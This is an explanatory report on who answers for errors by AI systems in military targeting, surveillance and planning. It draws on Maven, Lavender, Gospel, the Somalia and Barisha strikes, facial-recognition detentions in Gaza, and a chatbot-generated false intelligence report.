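# Accountability for errors of AI systems in military command, targeting and surveillance

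## Systems, law and kinds of accountability

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data, to find targets, watch people, plan operations and manage supplies. These systems make mistakes that can kill people. Accountability means being obliged to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. After a mistake, those who might owe that explanation include the operator who trusted the output, the commander who approved the strike, the state that fielded the system, the company that built it and the allies who shared its data.

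The US military already uses AI in targeting on a large scale. The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, combines intelligence from satellites, drones, radars and other sources and helps officers choose and approve targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary that takes the figure from Reuters. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. A deadly strike on a school in Minab during the same war has raised concerns about the US military's plans for AI in targeting, as Livingstone reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

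### Two types of system

An AI decision-support system analyses data and presents findings, targets or plans to a person, who decides. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, define autonomous weapons in much the same way (Sari, 2026).

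ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how an autonomous weapon works. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Its software compares the readings with a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person who switched the weapon on does not choose the specific target and probably will not know when or where it will strike. A weapon can do this without AI. Landmines fit the definition, and so does Phalanx, a gun system in service since 1980 that, according to Sari, searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement.

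Armed forces have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the many things called military AI. The early systems followed fixed rules, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The newer ones learn from large bodies of data, and their makers cannot always trace how an input led to an output. A system may describe a situation, predict what the enemy will do or recommend an action. Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used, recommends actions. It scores individuals on their phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and changes of address, then ranks them as possible targets. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets.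 Israel says a human must approve any lethal or destructive action.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems cause harm in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the harm from an autonomous weapon as direct, because a weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. That person is an obvious candidate to be held accountable, but may not have really exercised judgement, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit that researchers call automation bias.

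Most reported wartime uses of AI are for decision support. One reason is that decision-support systems can help wherever there is more data than analysts can read, while autonomous weapons are used only at the moment of attack. Armed forces also limit how they use autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person watching who can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening. A system that needs human approval before an attack also counts as decision support by definition, however brief the review. The reports are incomplete because states classify much of what they field.

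A system can also move easily between types. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has picked out, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system must be classified by how it is used. Some Ukrainian drones are also borderline cases. The manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that guides a drone to its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. The ICRC would count the drone as an autonomous weapon if the software picked a new target, but not if the drone only locked on to one the pilot had already chosen.

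### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise the path from a commander's aim to a strike and its aftermath as a targeting cycle. US and NATO doctrine use six phases, and other countries cut it differently. Setting out the checking of targets as a step of its own gives seven:

1. The commander, under political direction and with a planning staff, sets the aim and the limits. AI has had little direct part here. Blanchard and Bruun thought in 2025 that its use at this level was still more hope than fact, though AI-run wargames may colour the aims indirectly.
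2. Intelligence analysts find possible targets and list them. AI enters most heavily at this point: it recognises vehicles in drone footage, connects phone records, and ranks people or buildings.
3. Analysts and legal advisers check that each target is what the list says it is and that the law allows an attack. AI can gather the evidence for them. Commanders remain responsible for the verification, as Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, insist.
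4. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Software has helped with such estimates for decades, and one US start-up has advertised a chatbot that would help pick the munition.
5. A commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike, usually with a lawyer's advice, and assigns a unit to it. The AI system has by now shaped much of what the commander sees, including which targets come first.
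6. A pilot, gun crew or drone operator carries out the attack. AI can track the target up to the last moment: Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. This is the only step at which an autonomous weapon system acts.
7. Analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and the commander decides what to do next. AI can help them judge the damage, and their findings go back into the target lists.

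In real operations, steps overlap or run backwards, and in an urgent strike a handful of people may go through most of them in minutes. The order still helps in tracing responsibility. The checkers, the planners, the commander and the crew each have a chance to catch a false entry made at step 2 before it kills anyone. If an autonomous weapon makes a false match at step 6, the only person who might still catch it is a supervisor with a stop button, if there is one.

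Systems can also come to be used at a different stage of the cycle. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey describe how operators experimented with it and came to use it for targeting. An approval for video analysis might not cover targeting.

### Surveillance, planning and logistics

Much military AI is used for tasks other than selecting targets, such as surveillance. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a face-recognition system that the company says draws on 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues expect its uses to include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. Primer markets software that detects Russian speech in intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points.

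In command planning, AI systems compare courses of action, give early warning of enemy moves and run simulations. In logistics, they use sensor data to predict when a part will fail, and can plan routes for aerial refuelling. Some of these uses are less dangerous than generating lists of people to kill, but a mistaken face match or a badly translated phone call can become evidence for selecting a target, and a faulty maintenance forecast can lead to an aircraft flying when it should have been grounded.

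### Three rules of humanitarian law

Apart from the agreements on landmines, no treaty deals specifically with either type of system. In November 2026 the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text that may or may not be binding. The definition used in those talks does not cover decision-support systems.

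The general rules of international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in armed conflict, apply here. The three that matter most for targeting are stated most fully in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the ICRC considers all three rules customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An ordinary object becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite advantage at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only during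 that use, so a correct label can become wrong when the use changes.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Bombing one parked army lorry would break the rule if the blast was likely to bring down the occupied block of flats beside it. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected before the attack, so the death toll alone does not settle whether the attack was disproportionate.

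Feasible precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to verify a target and spare civilians, including the choice of weapon and timing. If an ammunition depot stands next to a market and nothing is lost by waiting, the attacker should wait until the stalls have closed.

The type of system changes when people have to apply these rules. An officer approving a target from a decision-support system assesses a particular building or person. The user of an autonomous weapon has to apply the rules when activating it and, on the ICRC's reading, has to do so for every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. States and scholars disagree about when such an "attack" legally begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last moment at which a human can make the assessment. With either type of system, the duty falls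 on people. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that the humans using a system must comply with the law and that the system cannot do so for them.

### Error, accident, breach and crime

An error is a wrong output or a wrong belief. An accident is harm that nobody intended. A breach is a failure to do what the law requires. A crime is conduct for which the law punishes an individual, and it normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a bad result. People confuse these after a strike goes wrong. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, observe that governments often call civilian deaths a "mistake", "tragedy" or "accident" to play down the failures behind them.

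A hypothetical strike shows how much the four can differ. A decision-support system detects lorries calling at a warehouse before dawn and lists it as a weapons store, but the building is a bakery. The listing is an error, and it remains only an error if an analyst sees people queuing for bread in new drone footage and deletes the entry.

Suppose the analysts make every check they can, the footage shows only closed doors and unmarked crates, and an informant wrongly confirms the story. The commander approves the strike, and it kills four bakers. The strike is an error and an accident, but quite possibly not a breach of the law, because the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available.

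If a drone had been free for an hour before the strike and could have shown the queue, but nobody looked, the attackers would probably have failed to take feasible precautions. That would be a breach even though everyone involved sincerely believed the building was a weapons store, but a crime requires more. If the commander had read a message saying that the building was probably a bakery and attacked anyway, a prosecutor could argue recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm. If the commander had known it was a bakery full of civilians and not a military objective, the attack would have been a war crime on any reading, even though the software's mistake was the same in every case.

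An attack can also break the law without any error. Even if the warehouse had held weapons, bombing it could have been unlawful if the expected deaths next door were excessive.

The real case that lawyers argue over most in these terms involved no reported AI. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 staff and patients. The insurgents it was meant to target were in a different building. The US military called the attack a tragic accident, disciplined sixteen service members and found no war crime. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) accepts that nobody meant to kill civilians but holds that the killings were either negligent or reckless, so calling the attack an accident does not settle whether it was a crime. Hathaway and Khan found that several international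 courts have treated recklessness as enough for criminal intent, though not consistently.

### Kinds of accountability

A criminal trial is only one way to hold someone accountable. The main kinds of accountability differ in who answers, to whom, for what and with what consequences.

| Kind | Who answers | To whom | For what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An individual, such as an operator or commander | A national, military or international court | A crime, including the required state of mind | Prison or another sentence |
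| Disciplinary | A member of the armed forces | Military superiors | Breaking orders, procedures or standards of duty | Reprimand, loss of rank or removal from post |
| State | The state responsible for the conduct | Other states or an international court | A breach of international law | A duty to stop and to repair the harm |
| Civil | A state, company or individual | The injured party, through a civil court | Harm from a wrongful act or a defective product | Damages |
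| Political | Ministers and senior officials | Parliament and voters | Policies, decisions and oversight | Loss of office, new laws or cuts in funding |
| Moral | Anyone who contributed to the harm | Victims, colleagues and the public | Wrongdoing or carelessness, lawful or not | Blame, apology or amends |

A single strike can lead to several of these kinds of accountability or none. The Kunduz strike led to discipline without prosecution, and a state can owe reparation even when no individual is guilty.

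The kind of accountability chosen affects what gets fixed. Hathaway and Khan drew on more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties and found that some errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from earlier ones. Hathaway, who wrote the part on reform without Khan, argues that widening individual criminal liability will not cure such faults, and that enforcing the state's duty to correct its systems would do more. The article raises the question of whether someone who sets up a faulty system must find and repair its faults, but it does not settle legal responsibility for AI. The argument still seems to apply to AI, because software that repeats the same misreading across thousands of targets is a systemic fault. There is also a dispute about whether AI can create a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible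 but nobody fairly can be.

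## How errors arise in AI-supported targeting

Deciding who should answer for a bad strike starts with finding where the error arose. An error can enter an AI decision-support system at seven points, from the stored data to the officer who reads the screen, and at each point someone made a choice that affected the result.

### From the data to the screen

The simplest errors come from outdated records. An analyst enters a building in a database as a barracks, the soldiers leave, and a clinic moves in. Years later, the software, working exactly as designed, puts the address on a list of barracks. The school at Minab may be an example. Livingstone reported that a wall had separated it from a naval compound by 2016. In such cases, investigators should question the analyst who made the entry and whoever was responsible for rechecking it.

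Training labels can also be wrong from the start, and a model trained on them will repeat the mistake wherever it is used. Training a single algorithm for Maven might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. If a labelling contractor marks milk tankers as fuel tankers, the trained model will mistake dairies for fuel depots.

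Accurate labels do not help much if the training images come from a different environment from the one where the model is used. Maven's training data leaned heavily towards deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of reporting by Bloomberg. The monitoring group Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder it. In Ukraine the algorithms also had trouble recognising Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In such cases the model receives a clear image of something it has not learned to recognise, and it either detects nothing or reports the closest match it has learned. Both the engineers who assembled the training set and the officer who sent the model to a new region without testing it there contributed to this error.

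In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, the lawyer Viveros Álvarez (2024) calls this weakness brittleness. For example, if fighters misuse one ambulance, the system could begin to treat all ambulances as military objectives. A narrow dataset could also lead a system to single out an ethnic group or count every civilian man as a combatant. Viveros Álvarez warns that such errors could happen but does not document a strike that happened this way.

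Models misclassify some inputs even when their training data is good. A model can label a blurred shape in drone video as a rocket launcher, or use a man's phone contacts to link him to an enemy commander when the two only went to the same school. The enemy can also cause errors deliberately, using decoys or inputs designed to be misclassified. Misclassification is the hardest error to attribute to a person because nobody chooses the individual wrong label. But developers chose what data the model would use, and whoever accepted the system decided how many mistakes were tolerable.

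Most models of this kind produce a score, and a person sets the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold flags more real combatants, but also more people who have done nothing. A commander who asks for more targets can get them this way without any new intelligence. Of the seven errors, this one is most plainly a human decision, and it should be easy to trace if someone recorded who changed the threshold and when.

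Next, the system merges data from different sources. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A two-hour-old phone location accurate to 300 metres, a fresh drone image and a report from an informant noted as having been unreliable can become one dot on one house on the map, without the age, the margin of error or the note. Two reports that trace back to the same informant may also look like independent confirmation. The integrators who designed the merging chose which details to keep. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that large language models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns over time. This adds another chance to lose context, because any summary of so many detections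 leaves out most of the detail.

Finally, a person can read more into an output than it contains. Maven draws a yellow box around a potential target. The box means that the pixels resemble a type of object the model has learned, such as a vehicle, but it doesn't show who is inside. People can misread scores in the same way. A score of 90 out of 100 means a 90% chance of being right only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten of the cases with that score were correct. The officer who approves the strike makes this error, but the designer who chose the box and the number contributed to it, as did whoever trained the officer. Automation bias makes the error more likely.

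### When combatants are rare

People often misread the error rates of these systems. Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 2% are combatants, and it flags 90% of the combatants and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,800 combatants and 4,900 other people, so about 73% of those flagged would not be combatants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
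| Everyone else | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags are right, or 27%. The system makes mistakes about a small share of the civilians, but there are 49 times as many civilians as combatants, so their small share is the larger number. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of combatants among the people screened (the base rate), s is the share of combatants the system flags, and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. With p = 0.02, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the share of flagged people who are combatants is 0.018 ÷ 0.067, or about 0.27.

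A supplier could truthfully call this system "90% accurate" because it finds 90% of combatants, or "95% accurate" because it classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 people correctly. A commander might take either figure to mean that at most 10% of the people flagged are civilians. That would be no more than 670 of the 6,700 people flagged, but 4,900 of them are civilians. To meet the 10% limit while still finding 1,800 combatants, the system could wrongly flag only 200 civilians, which is about 0.2% of all civilians instead of 5%.

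The share of flags that are correct also depends on where the system is used. If 20% of the people screened were combatants, as might be the case near a front line, 82% of the flags would be correct. If a supplier tested the system on a group in which half were combatants, 95% of the flags would be correct. An army could run that test honestly, get a good result, and then use the same software in a city where most of the people it flags are not combatants.

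Lowering the threshold further reduces the list's accuracy. Suppose the new setting finds 95% of combatants but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The list gains 100 more combatants and 4,900 more civilians, and the share of people on it who are combatants falls to 16%.

A second check does help, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Checking the 6,700 flagged people against a different source with the same error rates would leave 1,620 combatants and 245 others on the list, so 87% of those remaining would be combatants. Two systems that rely on the same phone data, however, will tend to be wrong about the same people.

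### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known target lists of this kind come from Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems. The main reports on them are two investigations by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

The first, in November 2023, reported that Gospel draws up its list of buildings from surveillance and other intelligence. The reports focus mainly on Gospel's pace and give no error rate. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machinery had produced 100 in a day. The Israeli military has described Gospel as a tool that makes recommendations to a human analyst, who is supposed to make the same identification independently.

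The second investigation, by Yuval Abraham in April 2024, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers and described Lavender in more detail. Engineers gave the system data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for similar features among the rest of Gaza's population and rated people from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers described nearly every error in the catalogue. One said that the number of people marked changed all the time because it depended on where the army set the threshold. Another complained that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in the training data and covered civil defence workers. Lavender reportedly flagged police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

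According to the same report, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Officers said they then spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

The reported 10% is therefore an error rate among people already flagged, unlike the 90% in the worked example, which was the share of combatants found. Applied to the whole list, it would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. There are reasons to doubt that the error rate was so low. Lavender reportedly covered most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, so 3,700 mistakes would mean wrongly flagging fewer than two people in every thousand. That is possible, partly because small children are easy to rule out, but it would be impressive for a system with mislabelled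 training data. The sample was also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which runs ministries as well as an armed wing, and an affiliated clerk is normally a civilian. If the army later lowered the threshold for flagging people, as the officers' remarks suggest it could, the early sample would no longer represent the list.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It says that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the military's position that such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The military also says that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts of the software are partly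 compatible, since a database that cross-references sources can feed a ranking, but they flatly disagree about what people did with the result. Records of how long each review took would settle much of this disagreement, but the military has not published any.

### How accurate Maven is

The published accuracy figures for Maven vary widely, and they measure how well it recognises objects such as vehicles, not whether a person is a combatant. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy in December 2017, a week into its first combat trials in the Middle East. Manson's book reports that the same generation of models detected objects with below 30% accuracy, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

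In February 2024, Bloomberg published the most quoted comparison of AI and human accuracy. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time.

These numbers come from different models, places and tests, and "accuracy" may not mean the same thing in each, so they can't be read as a trend. A model can find 80% of the vehicles in a video and still be wrong in most of its detections if it also mistakes enough rocks for vehicles. Maven is meant to be used with an analyst, but none of the figures measures how well the two perform together.

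The public accuracy figures are also old. They come from a test in early 2024, although the system supported thousands of strikes in 2026. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. This is plausible given how fast computer vision and language models have moved, but CSIS gives no newer recognition rate. The newer figures are about speed. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told Manson that language models have made targeting five times faster again. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without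 any loss of rigour, because people can check the AI's labels in the same interface, but this does not show that they do check them or how often they catch a mistake.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Another approach is to skip the software and count the dead. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, did this for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. US special forces received it at Baledogle airbase, as the version on Airwars's own site, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, explains. The method is a plain before-and-after comparison of alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of the investigation, sets out the numbers:

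| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled partly because there were more than twice as many strikes. But deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. If Maven had made targeting more precise and nothing else had changed, that figure should have fallen.

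Any of three other changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. The loosened rules already covered roughly the last nine months of the "before" period, so their start does not coincide with Maven's arrival. A month-by-month comparison, or one with a country that had the same rules but no Maven, would better separate the effects of the rules from those of Maven.

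A more basic difficulty is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and for some of the "after" period, possibly none did. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that special forces in Somalia at first found Maven useless and unplugged it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven cannot have caused deaths while it was disconnected, but it performed poorly when they plugged it back in, and its integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

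Counts of US strikes and casualties in Somalia also have limits. According to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), Airwars compiles its counts from US and Somali media, military statements, Amnesty International, freedom-of-information replies and Somali Twitter. The paper counted 329 likely US strikes in the Airwars data, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. The command also disputes the reported casualties. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that a US official called Amnesty's findings on several strikes in late 2017 "incorrect". Official counts can understate civilian deaths, because looser targeting standards can lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

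The study's data show no sign of the reduction in harm that advocates promised, which matters mostly because the burden of proof should lie with those who say that the technology saves lives. The study does not show that Maven killed anyone in Somalia, and Shabibi does not claim that it does.

### The Barisha strike

In one case the link between Maven and particular deaths is much closer. On the night of the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, most US surveillance was focused on his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Barakat was on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost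 his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat a vehicle near a raid as an enemy vehicle. The software contributed to that mistake only by bringing the vehicle to the commander's attention. An accuracy test would have scored the detection as a success, yet the men might have driven past unharmed if Maven had missed their vehicle. The commander had to decide quickly, with US troops on the ground nearby, and may have had other reasons to see a threat. Without the second review, nobody outside the military can say what those reasons were.

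### The case that AI spares civilians

People also make mistakes without AI. The analysts in the 2024 test were wrong 16% of the time, and there are no reports that AI was involved when a US gunship attacked the hospital in Kunduz. Supporters of military AI argue that many civilians die because nobody noticed them in time, and that software can detect more of them.

The volume of data is a good argument for using AI in targeting. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded footage that nobody watched. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Maven can mark schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue on the same map as the targets.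 If analysts use the time it saves to check targets, and the blue outlines are up to date, fewer civilians should die.

The case supporters cite most directly is the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The military did not use Maven in that strike. A member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another team member, who had seen US forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot". An early success came in Somalia, where an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes during a raid whom none of the human screeners had seen.

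This last example is the strongest because it actually happened, but it shows that detection improved, not that a civilian was saved. Barisha also began with successful detection. The other two examples are guesses about what a system would have done, made by people who helped build it. In Kabul, software that recognised cars and people would have helped only if it had given the crew a reason to doubt what they believed about the driver, or shown them the children nearby before they fired. A good system might do the second. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say it will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that this is easy to specify, since AI can quickly spot civilians and warning signs that people miss, but accepts that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

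AI's effect on civilians depends on how many strikes there are as well as how careful each one is. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Even if it made each strike much safer for civilians, commanders could use the time it saves to attack more targets. If AI halved the share of strikes that kill civilians, but an army carried out ten times as many strikes, five times as many would kill civilians. The army could still truthfully report that its targeting had become more accurate.

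## Errors in surveillance, command planning and logistics

AI errors can do serious harm without anyone approving a strike. Soldiers may detain a man because software wrongly matched his face to a photograph, or a helicopter may take off with a faulty part that software rated as sound. These errors are usually harder to trace than a mistaken strike, which has a place, a time and a short list of people who approved it. A wrong watchlist entry can sit unused for years while other agencies copy it, and the soldier who acts on it may not know where it came from.

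### Face matches and phone records

Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from stored photographs. If two lists are similar enough, it reports a match and a name. A separate record shows whether the army wants that person. The software can therefore misidentify someone, or it can identify them correctly when their record is wrong. Where few people in a crowd are wanted, false matches can outnumber true ones, for the same reason that most of the people flagged in the worked example above were not combatants.

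The best-documented military case comes from Gaza. *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes a programme that relies on technology from the Israeli company Corsight and from Google. Israeli military intelligence first used it to look for hostages and later to find anyone with ties to Hamas. It catalogued Palestinians' faces without their knowledge or consent, and one officer said it had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants, according to the Asharq Al-Awsat version of the article. Corsight advertises that its software needs less than half of a face to be visible.

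On 19 November 2023, Israeli soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint as he walked south with his family, and held him for 54 hours. He later said that soldiers had beaten him and that his nose and teeth hurt badly, according to *Mosab Abu Toha*, a case file by the Committee to Protect Journalists. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* reports that facial recognition had identified him and that the army told him on his release that his interrogation had been a "mistake".

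The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, lists the detention as an alleged misidentification, but the software may have identified Abu Toha correctly. In that case, the error lay in whatever made him a suspect. In its explanation, the army cited "intelligence indicating interactions between several civilians and terror organizations" and did not mention a face match. If that intelligence was wrong, more accurate facial recognition would not have helped him, and the person who should answer for the mistake would be an analyst.

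Communications surveillance produces the same kind of error. In 2015, The Intercept published US National Security Agency slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. They described SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for people whose travel and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. It picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slides labelled a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied it. His job included interviewing militants, so he travelled to many of the places a courier would.

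### Who can complain

The law on attacks does not cover most of these harms. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying power to intern civilians only for imperative reasons of security, and gives internees a right of appeal. A face match shows at most who someone is, so it can't justify internment by itself. Additional Protocol I requires captors to treat detainees humanely and to tell them promptly why they are being held.

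Human rights law also applies, and is the main protection outside hostilities. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids arbitrary detention and arbitrary interference with privacy. The International Court of Justice has held that the covenant still applies in wartime and in territory a state occupies. Israel and the United States dispute that the covenant binds them abroad.

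Someone wrongly detained can in principle go to the detaining state's courts. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention accepts complaints about any country, but its opinions are not binding. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, can consider complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted this procedure, and neither Israel nor the United States has.

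Secrecy stops many people before they get that far, because they need the secret file to prove that they have a case. Zaidan knew about his entry only because of the leak. He sued the US government, but in 2018 a judge dismissed his claim because he could not show that he was on a list of people to be killed. The judge let the claim of a fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, proceed, but dismissed it after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence on national security grounds. Someone whom soldiers stop at a checkpoint and release after an hour has even less evidence, and may never learn that a computer was involved.

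### Language models in planning

Command staffs have begun to use language models, which are trained on text and answer questions fluently. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the Iran war, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Thunderforge, a Pentagon project run by Scale AI with Microsoft and the arms maker Anduril, is meant to do more of the planning itself. The system would take in operational data, draft plans and orders, and play out the options in simulated wargames.

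Language models sometimes generate false information, and in spring 2026 this nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about the manifest of a ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

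Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the report and found that AI had helped to write it. One source called the report "entirely false". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

The second use of AI is more worrying for accountability. A chatbot's guess is recognizable as a guess in a chat window, but in the standard format it looked like any other report, and its readers apparently did not know how the analyst had produced it. A line at the top naming the tool and the sources behind each claim might have prompted the check hours earlier. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senators had demanded investigations.

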